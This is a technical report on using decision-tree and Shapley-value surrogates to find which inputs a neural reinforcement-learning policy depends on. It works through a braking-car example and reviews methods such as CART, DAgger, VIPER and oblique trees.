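# Decision-tree and Shapley-value surrogates for finding which inputs a neural policy uses

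## Neural policies, partial access and input boundaries

A neural policy is a neural network that chooses actions for an agent, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a car's emergency braking system. The network takes in numbers that describe what the agent perceives and outputs an action, or a score for each available action. Most such networks are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error using a reward signal. Training sets thousands or millions of numerical weights, but reading them does not reveal which inputs matter, or at what input values the action changes.

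Researchers have tried to find which inputs a neural policy uses by feeding inputs to its network and recording the outputs. One family of methods trains a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, to imitate the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) calls such an interpretable stand-in a surrogate model. Another family computes Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs using a rule from cooperative game theory. Both kinds of method can match the network's actions closely (fidelity) while naming inputs that the network does not use (a failure of faithfulness). To distinguish fidelity from faithfulness, an analyst needs an exact account of what the network's inputs are, what can be done with them, and what it means for an input to matter.

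### States, actions and return

The state of a robot vacuum cleaner is whatever describes its situation at a given moment, such as the battery charge, the distance to the charging dock and the amount of dirt passing under the brushes. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call these numbers state features. A perceptual feature is a named quantity of this kind, as opposed to a single pixel from a camera. In this example, the robot can either keep cleaning or head for the dock. Its policy is the function that maps each state to one of these actions, or to a probability for each.

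The designer attaches a reward to every step, perhaps a point for each gram of dirt and a heavy deduction if the battery dies under the sofa. The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot collects rewards of 1, 1 and 10 before it stops, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10.

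An action value, or Q-value, is the return an agent can expect from taking a particular action in a particular state and then following its policy. If cleaning has a Q-value of 6 and docking has 4, a robot that maximises return keeps cleaning. Many policy networks output one estimated Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest. Others output probabilities. This report uses "score" for both.

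The visited states are the states an agent encounters under a given policy, together with how often it encounters them. A robot that turns for home at 30% charge never reaches the far side of the house with 2% left, though its network will still return an action if given that state as input. In *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, Pokou (2026) writes the frequencies as a discounted occupancy, in which a set of states $B$ has weight $(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(S_t \in B)$, so earlier visits count for more. A simple count of visits over recorded episodes is more common in practice.

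Beechey and colleagues also separate an agent's behaviour (which action it takes) from the outcomes of that behaviour (the reward it then collects). Input boundaries concern only behaviour. A rug that tangles the brushes may ruin the robot's return without influencing its choice to clean, because its state includes nothing about rugs.

### What an analyst can get at

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access to an AI system by how much of its internals an analyst can see. With black-box access, the analyst designs inputs, submits them and studies the outputs. White-box access adds full access to the weights, the activations (intermediate numbers inside the network) and the gradients (rates at which the output changes as an input or a weight changes), and the ability to train the network further. Grey-box access includes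 many levels in between. For example, an analyst might see the activations, or the probabilities behind a choice, and nothing more.

For the vacuum cleaner, an analyst with black-box access can submit an invented battery level and see whether the robot would turn for home. If the analyst can also read the action scores, each query shows how close the robot is to switching actions. With white-box access, the analyst can sometimes rule out an input without an experiment. If every weight on the connections leaving the dirt sensor is zero, the dirt reading cannot affect the action in any state. If some of those weights are nonzero, even an analyst with full access may not be able to tell whether the reading affects the action, because contributions along different paths through the network can cancel.

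A stricter kind of black box does not allow queries. In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) assume an observer who records states, actions and rewards in order but cannot see inside the agent or its environment. They also assume that each state is a list of real-valued features with plain meanings, so they do not have to extract such features from raw perception. The observer learns only about states the agent visits, though starting the agent in unusual places can widen that set. Bewley and Lawry used random starting points in a small test, where they gathered 10,000 samples from episodes of a car on a straight road, with position and speed as the two features.

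Usage of "grey-box" varies a good deal, and a reader who moves between literatures can easily be misled:

- NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by what the attacker knows. Its grey-box attacker might know the network's architecture without its weights, or the weights without the training data, or the feature representation. An attacker who sees confidence scores but knows nothing about how the model came about still counts as black-box, whereas Casper and colleagues put sampling probabilities on the grey side.
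- For Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a grey-box investigator holds the logs, prompts and action traces of a deployed system but none of the model's internals. They describe their three levels as idealized.
- *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024) applies the word to models and not to access. There a grey-box model is an ensemble of opaque models, such as neural networks, with transparent ones, such as linear regression.

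Definitions of "white-box" access also vary. NIST includes access to the training data, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, typically excludes it.

For tree and Shapley methods, partial access means that the analyst can query the network on chosen inputs and read its outputs, and perhaps one layer of features, but does not trace the computation through the weights. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) come close to this in *ReShap*. They ran trained game-playing policies for 1,000 episodes per environment, recorded the action at every visited state, and described each state by 16 numbers from a convolutional feature extractor (a network component that condenses images). For the Atari games, the extractor's input was four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values.

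Casper and colleagues object that query access leaves evaluators with far too many possible inputs to try. Evaluators therefore choose inputs by rules of thumb, and those choices bias the conclusions. Ten settings for each of 16 features already make $10^{16}$ combinations. Anyone working by query has to decide which region of inputs the answer should cover, and that decision changes the answer.

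### A braking policy

A much smaller policy makes this easier to see. A car approaches an obstacle. The policy receives the distance $d$ to the obstacle, between 0 and 40 metres, and the closing speed $v$, between 0 and 20 metres per second. It has two actions, to brake or to continue, and it brakes when

$$d < 2v,$$

that is, when the car would reach the obstacle in under two seconds at its present speed. At 10 m/s it brakes inside 20 metres. At 5 m/s it brakes inside 10.

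Distance and speed are independent, and each is uniform over its range. Real traffic differs, since a car that brakes in good time is rarely 5 metres from a wall at 20 m/s, but the uniform distribution makes the sums exact. The policy brakes in half of all states. The probability of braking is $v/20$ given only the speed and $1 - d/40$ given only the distance.

The car also has a second distance sensor, whose reading $d'$ always equals $d$. The network takes $d'$ as an input, but its value never affects the output. An analyst with the weights might discover this quickly, while one without them has to find it out by experiment.

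The analyst wants to know which features this network's action depends on and at which values the action changes. Together, these make up the policy's input boundary. The correct answer is that the action depends on distance (from the first sensor) and speed, but not on the second sensor, and changes along the line $d = 2v$.

### Where the action changes

With several actions to choose from, the boundary needs some care. Write $q_i(x)$ for the network's score for action $i$ at input $x$. The action boundary between actions $i$ and $j$ is the set of inputs at which the two are tied for best:

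$$B_{ij} = \{x : q_i(x) = q_j(x) = \max_k q_k(x)\}.$$

An input lies on the boundary only if two actions tie for best there. Suppose the car can also coast, and at some input braking and accelerating both score 3 while coasting scores 5. Braking and accelerating are tied, but the car coasts, and it still coasts if the input shifts a little. Pokou's June paper uses the wider set of all states where two given actions have equal value, which it calls the indifference set. It notes that when the values vary continuously, the true boundary lies inside the union of these sets.

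An analyst who sees a policy's actions but not its scores cannot check for ties directly. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, defines the boundary between actions $i$ and $j$ using only the actions. It is the set of points that can be approached arbitrarily closely both through states where the policy takes $i$ and through states where it takes $j$. If a network's scores are continuous, $i$ and $j$ tie for the top score at every such point, because no action can outscore $i$ at a point approached through states where $i$ wins, and the same holds for $j$. The converse can fail, since two scores may meet at a point and separate again with the same action ahead on all sides. Pokou writes about optimal policies, but the definition uses only the map from states to actions, so it applies equally to a suboptimal network.

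A small number of queries can locate such an edge when there are few features. With the speed fixed at 10 m/s, the policy brakes at a distance of 0 metres and continues at 40 metres, so its action switches somewhere between. Querying the midpoint shows which half contains the switch, and the search then repeats on that half. Twelve midpoints locate the switch to within a centimetre, provided the action switches only once along the line. The search is harder with more features, but attackers of image classifiers have long done something similar. NIST describes one such method, the Boundary Attack, which makes a random walk along a classifier's decision boundary using only the labels it returns.

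Each such search returns the threshold for one speed. The threshold is 10 metres at 5 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s, so no single number is "the braking distance". With two features the boundary is a curve, but with 16 it is generally a 15-dimensional surface that has to be summarised.

Pokou's June paper measures a policy's complexity on a grid by counting the neighbouring pairs of states that receive different actions. On a grid with steps of one metre and one metre per second, the braking policy assigns different actions to 60 of the 1,660 neighbouring pairs, or 3.6%. The paper computed exact optimal policies for eleven variants of two-variable problems in stock ordering and queue admission. In all of them, states with the same action formed large, contiguous regions with simple switching lines. The best classifier that learned these regions directly gave the wrong action on 0.83% of states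 in the inventory problems, compared with 21% for fitted Q iteration, which first estimates action values and then derives the policy from them.

The comparison favored the classifiers because they learned from the optimal actions and the value-based methods did not. An analyst who can query a finished policy has the same advantage, since they can get the policy's own action at any input. The simplicity of the policies is harder to carry over. The problems were small, with ordered states, and were chosen because their optimal policies tend to have regular shapes. A network trained on video frames is not guaranteed to have that regularity.

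The same paper explains why the return is a poor guide to where a policy's boundaries lie. In a problem with two actions, a single wrong choice lowers the expected return by the difference between the two optimal action values. Where those values vary continuously, the difference shrinks to zero at the optimal policy's boundary. A copy of a near-optimal policy could therefore switch actions in slightly the wrong place and earn almost the same return, so finding where the action changes requires looking at the actions themselves.

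### Which features matter

The natural test of whether a feature matters is to change only that feature and see whether the output changes. More precisely, a feature is relevant on a range $R$ of inputs if $R$ contains two inputs that differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

In the braking example, with the speed at 10 m/s and the second sensor at 20 metres, the policy stops braking when the first sensor's reading rises from 19 to 21 metres, so the first sensor is relevant. With both sensors at 20 metres, the policy starts braking when the speed rises from 9 to 11 m/s, so speed is relevant. Changing the second sensor's reading alone never affects whether the policy brakes.

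"Output" can mean the action or the scores behind it, and an analyst has to say which is under study, because an input can be relevant to one and not the other. If a higher battery charge raised the vacuum cleaner's Q-values for cleaning and docking by the same amount, charge would be relevant to the scores but not to the action. The action depends only on which Q-value is larger, so different sets of Q-values can produce the same boundary between cleaning and docking.

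The effect of the range is less intuitive than the effect of the choice of output. The verdicts change across the rows below even though the network, the features and the definition stay the same.

| Range of inputs | First sensor $d$ | Second sensor $d'$ | Speed $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of readings the network accepts | relevant | not relevant | relevant |
| Visited states only, where the sensors always agree | not relevant | not relevant | relevant |
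| Speed fixed at 10 m/s, sensors free | relevant | not relevant | not relevant |
| Speeds up to 5 m/s, both sensors at 10 m or more | not relevant | not relevant | not relevant |

In the last row, the car is slow and the obstacle is far enough away that the policy never brakes, so no input matters there. Qian and colleagues found a real example. One of their policies for the game Ms. Pac-Man, trained with an algorithm called A2C, took only one of the nine available actions throughout its recorded play, and the Shapley-based importance of every feature was negligible. This result was right for the states that policy visited. It doesn't show that the network doesn't use its inputs in general, because the recording contains no evidence about other states.

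In the second row, neither sensor passes the test, even though distance affects the braking. This happens because the visited states contain no pair of inputs in which one sensor changes and the other stays the same. It can only happen when a range is missing some combinations of the features' values. If a range contains every combination, any two inputs with different outputs can be joined by a chain that changes one feature at a time, and the output has to change at some link of the chain. So on a complete range, at least one feature is relevant whenever the output varies, but this isn't guaranteed on visited states.

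### Relevance and prediction

How well a feature predicts the action is not a reliable measure of its relevance. The two sensors are identical as predictors, since the probability of braking is $1 - d/40$ given the first reading and $1 - d'/40$ given the second. No amount of recorded driving can show which sensor the network uses, because a network that used only the second sensor, the average of the two readings, or the smaller reading would have produced exactly the same record.

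An analyst with query access can distinguish them with two queries. When the speed is 10 m/s, the first sensor reads 19 metres and the second reads 21, the policy brakes. When the readings are swapped, it continues. The average reading is 20 and the smaller reading is 19 in both queries, which rules out those alternatives as well. The passive observer in Bewley and Lawry's setting cannot run this experiment.

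The car never meets disagreeing sensors and the network never trained on them, so its response to them in this experiment could be an accident of training with no bearing on how it drives. Qian and colleagues have a related worry that hiding features one at a time can create states unlike any in the data and make the resulting attributions unreliable. These concerns matter for questions about normal driving, where the two sensors could reasonably be treated as a single feature called distance. But somebody who asks which sensor the network uses probably wants to know what happens when mud covers one of them, and that requires testing states outside the record. The answer matters for the braking policy because only a fault in the first sensor is harmful.

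Statisticians and machine-learning researchers met the same difficulty in data long before anyone raised it for neural policies. In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) built an example with five yes-or-no features and eight equally likely cases. The fourth feature is always the opposite of the second, and the fifth is always the opposite of the third. The label is "yes" when exactly one of the first two features is "yes". They applied four definitions of relevance to this example. Under one definition all five features were relevant, under another none were, and under the other two only the first was. They therefore proposed two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it reduces predictive accuracy, which is true only of the first feature here. A feature is weakly relevant if it can improve accuracy when added to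 some subset of the others. The second and fourth features are weakly relevant because either can replace the other. The third and fifth are irrelevant.

John and colleagues studied prediction from data, and for that purpose the second and fourth features are interchangeable. With a network, we can also ask which of the two it uses. If the network computes its output from the first two features, flipping the second changes the output and flipping the fourth does not, regardless of the data.

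Their example also shows why testing features one at a time can fail. Neither feature predicts the label on its own, because the label is "yes" in half the cases whether that feature is "yes" or "no". Yet the two features together determine the label, just as the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase together control one light. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't tell you whether the light is on, even though flipping that switch always changes it. A search for features that individually correlate with the action would discard both features.

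Changing one feature at a time detects the joint effect in the staircase case from any starting point, but it can more easily miss other joint effects, because relevance is defined over every starting point in the range and an experiment tests only a few. For example, no speed in the range makes the car brake at a distance of 40 metres, so an analyst who varied only the speed from there would wrongly conclude that speed is irrelevant.

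An input can also be associated with an output that does not depend on it. John and colleagues made a second data set in which the label follows a rule on four features, and another feature outside the rule matches the label 75% of the time. Three standard tree-building programs of the day put that feature at the root of the tree, where the first and most influential test is made. Removing the feature beforehand reduced the error of one program, C4.5, from 18.8% to zero. If the rule had been a neural policy and the tree its surrogate, the tree's first test would have used an input that the policy ignores.

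Some features affect a policy's output only in states the agent never visits. Suppose the braking policy had an input for road temperature and doubled its braking distance below −10 °C, but the car was only ever driven in Seville, where roads don't get that cold. Temperature would be irrelevant on the visited states but relevant on the full input range. No record of the car's driving, however long, would show the effect, though it would appear if the car were driven somewhere cold enough. A claim that a policy "does not use" a feature is therefore not very informative unless the range is specified.

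Queries can also prove relevance more easily than irrelevance. If two inputs differ in only one feature and produce different actions, that proves the feature is relevant. But even if a million such pairs show no difference in action, the feature may still matter for inputs nobody tried, such as when a second sensor overrides the others at readings under 10 centimetres. Without a proof from the weights, a conclusion that a feature is irrelevant depends on how the analyst chose the inputs.

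A surrogate can also get one half of the input boundary right and the other wrong. Suppose its rule is that the car brakes when $d' < 2v$. This rule matches the network's action on every visited state and places the change in action at exactly the right distance for every speed, but it uses the wrong sensor.

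## Decision trees fitted to a policy

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input. Each test compares one feature with a number, for example by checking whether the distance is at most 20 metres. The result determines the next test, and the series ends at a leaf, which holds an action. To fit a tree to a policy, an analyst collects inputs, records the network's action for each one, and runs a standard tree-building program on the pairs. Researchers call this distillation, and call the network the teacher, expert or oracle. The resulting tree depends on how the program picks its tests and which inputs the analyst collected.

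### How CART picks a test

Most of the work on policies uses CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a method that Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the inputs in one group and searches for the single test that best separates the actions. It measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity,

$$1 - \sum_a p_a^2,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of the group at which the policy takes action $a$. Impurity is 0 if the whole group gets the same action and 0.5 if two actions are equally common. For every feature and every threshold, the program computes the average impurity of the two groups that the test would create, weighted by their sizes, and keeps the test with the lowest average. It then splits each new group the same way until no test helps or the tree reaches a size limit. It never goes back to revise an earlier test.

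The braking policy brakes when $d < 2v$, which covers half of all inputs, so the impurity starts at 0.5. A test on distance at $t$ metres lowers it by

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{40}\left(1-\frac{t}{40}\right),$$

which is largest at 20 metres, where it equals 0.125. A tree with only this test brakes inside 20 metres, continues outside, and agrees with the policy on 75% of inputs.

A test on speed at 10 m/s or on the second distance sensor at 20 metres lowers the impurity by exactly as much. In a finite sample, chance differences in the data decide between distance and speed. The two distance sensors always agree in recorded driving, so the program has to choose between them arbitrarily, for example by column order. The tree can therefore end up with good thresholds on the wrong sensor.

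Suppose CART uses distance (from the first sensor) for the first split. It next splits both halves on speed, at about 6.3 m/s for distances under 20 metres and about 13.7 m/s beyond. The tree now has four leaves and agrees with the policy on 86.6% of inputs. Thresholds of 5 and 15 m/s would have given 87.5%, but CART chooses the test that most lowers the impurity, which isn't always the one that most raises agreement.

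### Reading thresholds and leaves

The tests on the path to a leaf limit each feature to a range, so each leaf covers a box of inputs. An analyst who takes the tree as a description of the policy would conclude that the network takes a single action throughout each box. The tree's action boundaries lie where boxes with different actions meet. If no test uses a feature, the tree's action doesn't depend on it, and the analyst may infer that the network's doesn't either.

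Single thresholds matter less than they seem to. The four-leaf tree splits first at 20 metres, but the policy's true boundary passes through 20 metres only at 10 m/s. Even the tree's action changes there only for speeds between 6.3 and 13.7 m/s. At 18 m/s, for example, both the tree and the policy brake on either side of 20 metres.

A tree has to use steps to approximate the slanted line more closely. One such tree divides the distance range into $k$ equal slabs and gives each slab its own speed threshold, set at the midpoint of the boundary within that slab. This tree has $2k$ leaves. In each slab it is wrong on two small triangles, one on each side of the threshold, and the triangles together make up $1/(4k)$ of the inputs. It needs 25 slabs, or 50 leaves, for 99% agreement.

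No other arrangement of single-feature tests with the same number of leaves does better than the slabs. If distance and speed are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the boundary is the diagonal of a square. A leaf whose box contains a stretch of the diagonal of width $\ell$ also contains the whole $\ell \times \ell$ square around that stretch, and the leaf's single action is wrong on half of that square. The widths add up to 1, so a tree with $L$ leaves disagrees with the policy on at least $1/(2L)$ of inputs, which the slabs achieve.

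Trees for realistic policies get much bigger than this. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted CART trees to policies with 50 input features. Each tree had about 1,800 tests at a maximum depth of 15, and about 4,200 at depth 20. These trees are too large to read test by test, so the paper counts how often each feature appears. The distance to the nearest target appears in 18% of tests, the number of communication links in 12%, and the distance to the edge of the area in 9%. The paper offers these counts as an audit trail for the controller's behaviour.

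I would not lean on such counts, the braking policy suggests, and the reason is easy to check.

The 50-leaf tree has 24 tests on distance and 25 on speed. Cutting the speed into slabs instead swaps the two counts without changing the agreement. If half of the distance tests are moved to the second sensor, the tree still gives the same action in every visited state, but about a quarter of its tests are now on an input that the network ignores.

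*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a tree's tests as the features and values the agent uses to choose its action. This description is true by construction when the tree itself controls the agent, but when the tree is a surrogate for a network, the description is a hypothesis about the network.

### Which inputs to label

Researchers were fitting trees to neural networks well before deep reinforcement learning. In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, which grows a tree by querying a trained network and can generate new inputs for the network to label. The new inputs matter because each split leaves fewer examples for the splits below it. The 2026 trees were fitted to 100,000 labelled states, an average of about 55 per leaf at depth 15 and about 24 at depth 20.

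*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a tree-fitting method that first fits a probability distribution to the available inputs. To split a leaf, the method draws new inputs directly from the part of the distribution that falls in that leaf's region, queries the model at each one, and picks the test that most reduces Gini impurity. Born-again trees, an older method, drew inputs from the whole input space and discarded those outside the leaf's region, which left very few for the deeper leaves. On a policy for mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the 2017 method's tree matched the policy on 81.3% of test states, compared with 78.6% for plain CART.

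The distribution is a mixture of bell curves, and the features vary independently within each one. For the braking car, the method would therefore generate inputs at which the two sensors disagree. The network's outputs for those inputs depend only on the first sensor, which gives the tree-builder evidence that recorded driving lacks.

Invented inputs can make the tree worse, though. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, queried networks at random points in a box around the states the networks visited. Some of these points were impossible. For example, a pendulum's state includes the sine and cosine of its angle, and most random pairs of numbers don't match any angle. The mountain-car network also behaved oddly in some corners of the box that it never visited, and shallow trees trained on points from those corners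 performed worse. Whether this behaviour counts as an error in the data or a fact about the network depends on which inputs the analyst wants to describe.

### Why the network's own episodes are not enough

The obvious alternative is to record the network in action and train the tree on the recordings. But once the tree is in control, it eventually makes a mistake that puts the agent in a state the network would have avoided. The training data contains little or nothing about what to do there, so the tree makes another mistake.

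Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a copy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes in an episode of $T$ steps. The chance of an error at some point is roughly $T\varepsilon$, and after one the copy may be wrong for the rest of the episode. A tree that errs at one state in 1,000 could make 90 mistakes in 300 steps, compared with an average of 0.3 if its errors were independent. The bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the number of mistakes does grow this fast.

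Engelhardt and colleagues describe a second problem with a good network's episodes. An agent that balances a pole well keeps it almost upright nearly all the time, so these states far outnumber those in which it had to recover.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to a tree, it works like this:

1. Run the network, record the states and its actions, and train a first tree.
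2. Let the tree control the agent and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the network for its action at each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new tree on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

Write $J$ for the total cost that a policy runs up over an episode, $\pi^*$ for the network and $\hat\pi$ for the best copy. After enough rounds, the guarantee is

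$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available copy on the states gathered over all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the largest performance loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is small and the total performance loss grows in proportion to $T$, but when one wrong action ends the episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the growth is quadratic again. The guarantee is also weak for a tree that is too small to copy the network, because $\varepsilon_N$ stays large however many rounds the analyst runs.

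In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger's extra rounds produced copies that scored higher than those trained on the expert's episodes alone.

DAgger trains the final tree on both states that the network visits and states reached by early, poorly performing trees. The final tree therefore describes the network's responses over a mixture of states that no single policy would produce.

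### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted trees small enough for software to prove safety properties about them, and DAgger's trees were too large. Their algorithm, VIPER, keeps the DAgger loop but resamples the collected states before training each tree. It draws a state $s$ with probability proportional to

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

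where $V(s)$ is the return the network can expect from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the Q-value of action $a$ there. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action. If braking is worth 10 and continuing 9.8, the weight is 0.2. If continuing would cause a crash worth −90, the weight is 100, and the state turns up 500 times as often in the training data.

VIPER derives its weight from the return that a tree loses relative to the network, which equals the expected sum of $V(s) - Q(s, \hat\pi(s))$ over the states the tree visits. It replaces the tree's action in each term with the worst action, which gives an upper limit that doesn't depend on the tree's choice. This can overstate the loss when there are more than two actions. If three actions have values 10, 9.9 and −90, the weight is 100 even for a tree that only ever confuses the first two.

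With this weighted loss and a suitable learner, DAgger's guarantee becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1)$$

with high probability. The factor $u$ has moved inside $\varepsilon_N$, where it applies only to states the copy gets wrong. A copy that is accurate wherever mistakes are expensive can thus have a much better bound than before. CART is not a suitable learner, however. The proof needs a convex loss, and the loss for decision trees isn't convex, so Bastani and colleagues present VIPER itself as a heuristic. For networks that output action probabilities and no Q-values, it uses the logarithm of each probability instead. The weight then depends on how firmly the network rejects an action, which may or may not track the reward at stake.

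Bastani and colleagues give a small example in which plain action agreement can favor the worse policy. In a version with convenient numbers, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with positions from −9 to 9. It can step down at position −8 for a reward of 30, or walk to the right-hand end for a reward of 29.5. The network walks left and steps down at −8. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network at nine of the ten positions it passes through, but it misses the turn and gets no reward. A copy that always goes right agrees at one position in ten and gets 29.5. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the loss should count reward, which makes sense for building a controller. But the copy that always goes left is much more useful to an analyst who wants to know what the network does.

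The same conflict arises at every action boundary. For a network that picks the larger of two Q-values, VIPER's weight is the gap between them, which is zero at the boundary, so the resampling removes the inputs that would show where the boundary lies.

Suppose the gap for the braking policy grows in proportion to $|d - 2v|$. Under VIPER's weights, the slab tree's error falls to $1/(8k^2)$:

| Slabs | Leaves | Disagreement, inputs weighted equally | Disagreement, VIPER's weights |
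|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 6.25% | 0.8% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% | 0.02% |

An eight-leaf tree is more than 99% accurate on the resampled data, even though it takes a different action from the network on one input in sixteen. This helps explain why VIPER can work with small trees.

In the 2018 results, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) got the perfect score of 21 on the Atari game Pong, using seven numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a version of cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

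The cart-pole result mostly shows that the task is easy. A single test on one of the four features keeps the pole up for 200 steps, so a perfect score reveals almost nothing about how the network uses the other three. A simplified version of Pong shows more clearly that a tree can behave differently from the network it was extracted from. The 31-node tree played perfectly in trials, but a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail there, so anyone who had read the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network.

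### Training the tree directly

Several groups have since trained trees directly on the reward instead of having them imitate a network. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) argued that a tree fitted to a trained network can be arbitrarily worse than the network, and larger than necessary because it copies useless detail. They changed the task so that the agent's actions include choosing the next test, which makes the learned policy equivalent to a tree.

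Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, searched for the best tree with at most eight leaves in 13 small problems. With two hours of computing, their method matched or beat VIPER on 11. One of the larger gaps between the two methods was on a 12-by-12 frozen lake, where the agent slides unpredictably and has to avoid holes. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1, their tree scored 0.68 and VIPER's scored 0.19. Vos and Verwer traced 10,000 runs and found that VIPER had used leaves on the right-hand side of the lake, which the teacher often visited but the small tree never reached, and had too few remaining to avoid the holes on the left. Their method needs a complete mathematical description of the environment, and it did worse than VIPER in the time allowed on tic-tac-toe, the largest of the problems.

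Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained trees directly with the gradient methods used for networks. On a pendulum task their trees averaged −323, compared with −854 for the better of two distilled trees and −191 for a network. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, their trees scored −57, the better distilled tree −150 and the network 241. Direct training produced better small trees than distillation on both tasks, but on LunarLander no small tree that tests one feature per split came close to the network.

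Larger distilled trees generally do better. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) used trees with up to 1,024 leaves, which matched the teacher on most tasks but fell well short on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. On LunarLander the tree outscored its teacher. A tree that scores higher than a deterministic network must choose different actions in some states.

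A directly trained tree replaces a network and can't explain one that already exists, but an analyst can read the policy directly because the tree is the policy. Marton and colleagues show this with an agent that crosses a small grid past some lava to reach a goal. The tree's tests showed that the agent kept an empty square to its left and avoided stepping into lava, but did not take into account where the goal was. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did the neural policies. An analyst with only a neural policy and a tree distilled from it would have had to check that the network followed the same rule as the tree.

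### Slanted tests and linear leaves

The 50 leaves in the braking example are the price of testing one feature at a time. If the analyst adds the ratio $d/v$ as a feature, a single test, $d/v < 2$, is exact. Somebody has to think of that ratio first, of course. An oblique tree can find something equivalent by itself, because each of its tests compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold:

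$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n \le \tau.$$

For the braking policy, $d - 2v < 0$ does the job with two leaves.

Engelhardt and colleagues compared oblique trees with CART trees on seven control tasks, using a loop much like DAgger's. Oblique trees reached the required score on all seven with at most seven levels of tests. On LunarLander, an oblique tree needed only two levels and 31 parameters, compared with the network's 9,797, while CART trees failed to reach the score at any depth up to ten. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also used oblique tests to get compact programs that matched their teachers.

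The cost is that each test becomes harder to read. For cart-pole, Engelhardt and colleagues found the single rule

$$4.904x - 0.1829v + 19.1497\theta + 1.5203\omega \le -0.0003,$$

where $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. All four features appear. Yet setting the weight on the cart's velocity to zero made essentially no difference to the reward. The size of a weight isn't a safe guide either, partly because it depends on the units, and in many of their other trees the largest weight did not belong to the most important feature. Duplicated inputs make things worse. For the braking car, $0.5d + 0.5d' - 2v < 0$ fits recorded driving perfectly, and so does any other division of the weight between the two sensors.

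A linear model tree keeps single-feature tests but puts a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action, which suits policies with continuous outputs such as engine thrust. If the braking network's score for braking exceeds its score for continuing by $2v - d$, one leaf with that formula reproduces the gap exactly, and the tree needs no tests. Real policies can need many more leaves. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022) used a tree with 681 leaves, at depths from 5 to 15 and with five formulas in each, for a network that docks a ship with five control inputs. The paper acknowledges that the tree is too large for a person to work through, though parts of it are readable. An earlier paper on the same ship, *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022), found that such trees performed similarly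 to the network but did not approximate it optimally.

### Converting a network exactly

An analyst who has the network's weights can build a tree without sampling. Many policy networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula. A tree can therefore test the units in turn and store the formula for each pattern in a leaf. Each test uses a weighted sum of the network's inputs rather than a single input, and the tree's output equals the network's at every input.

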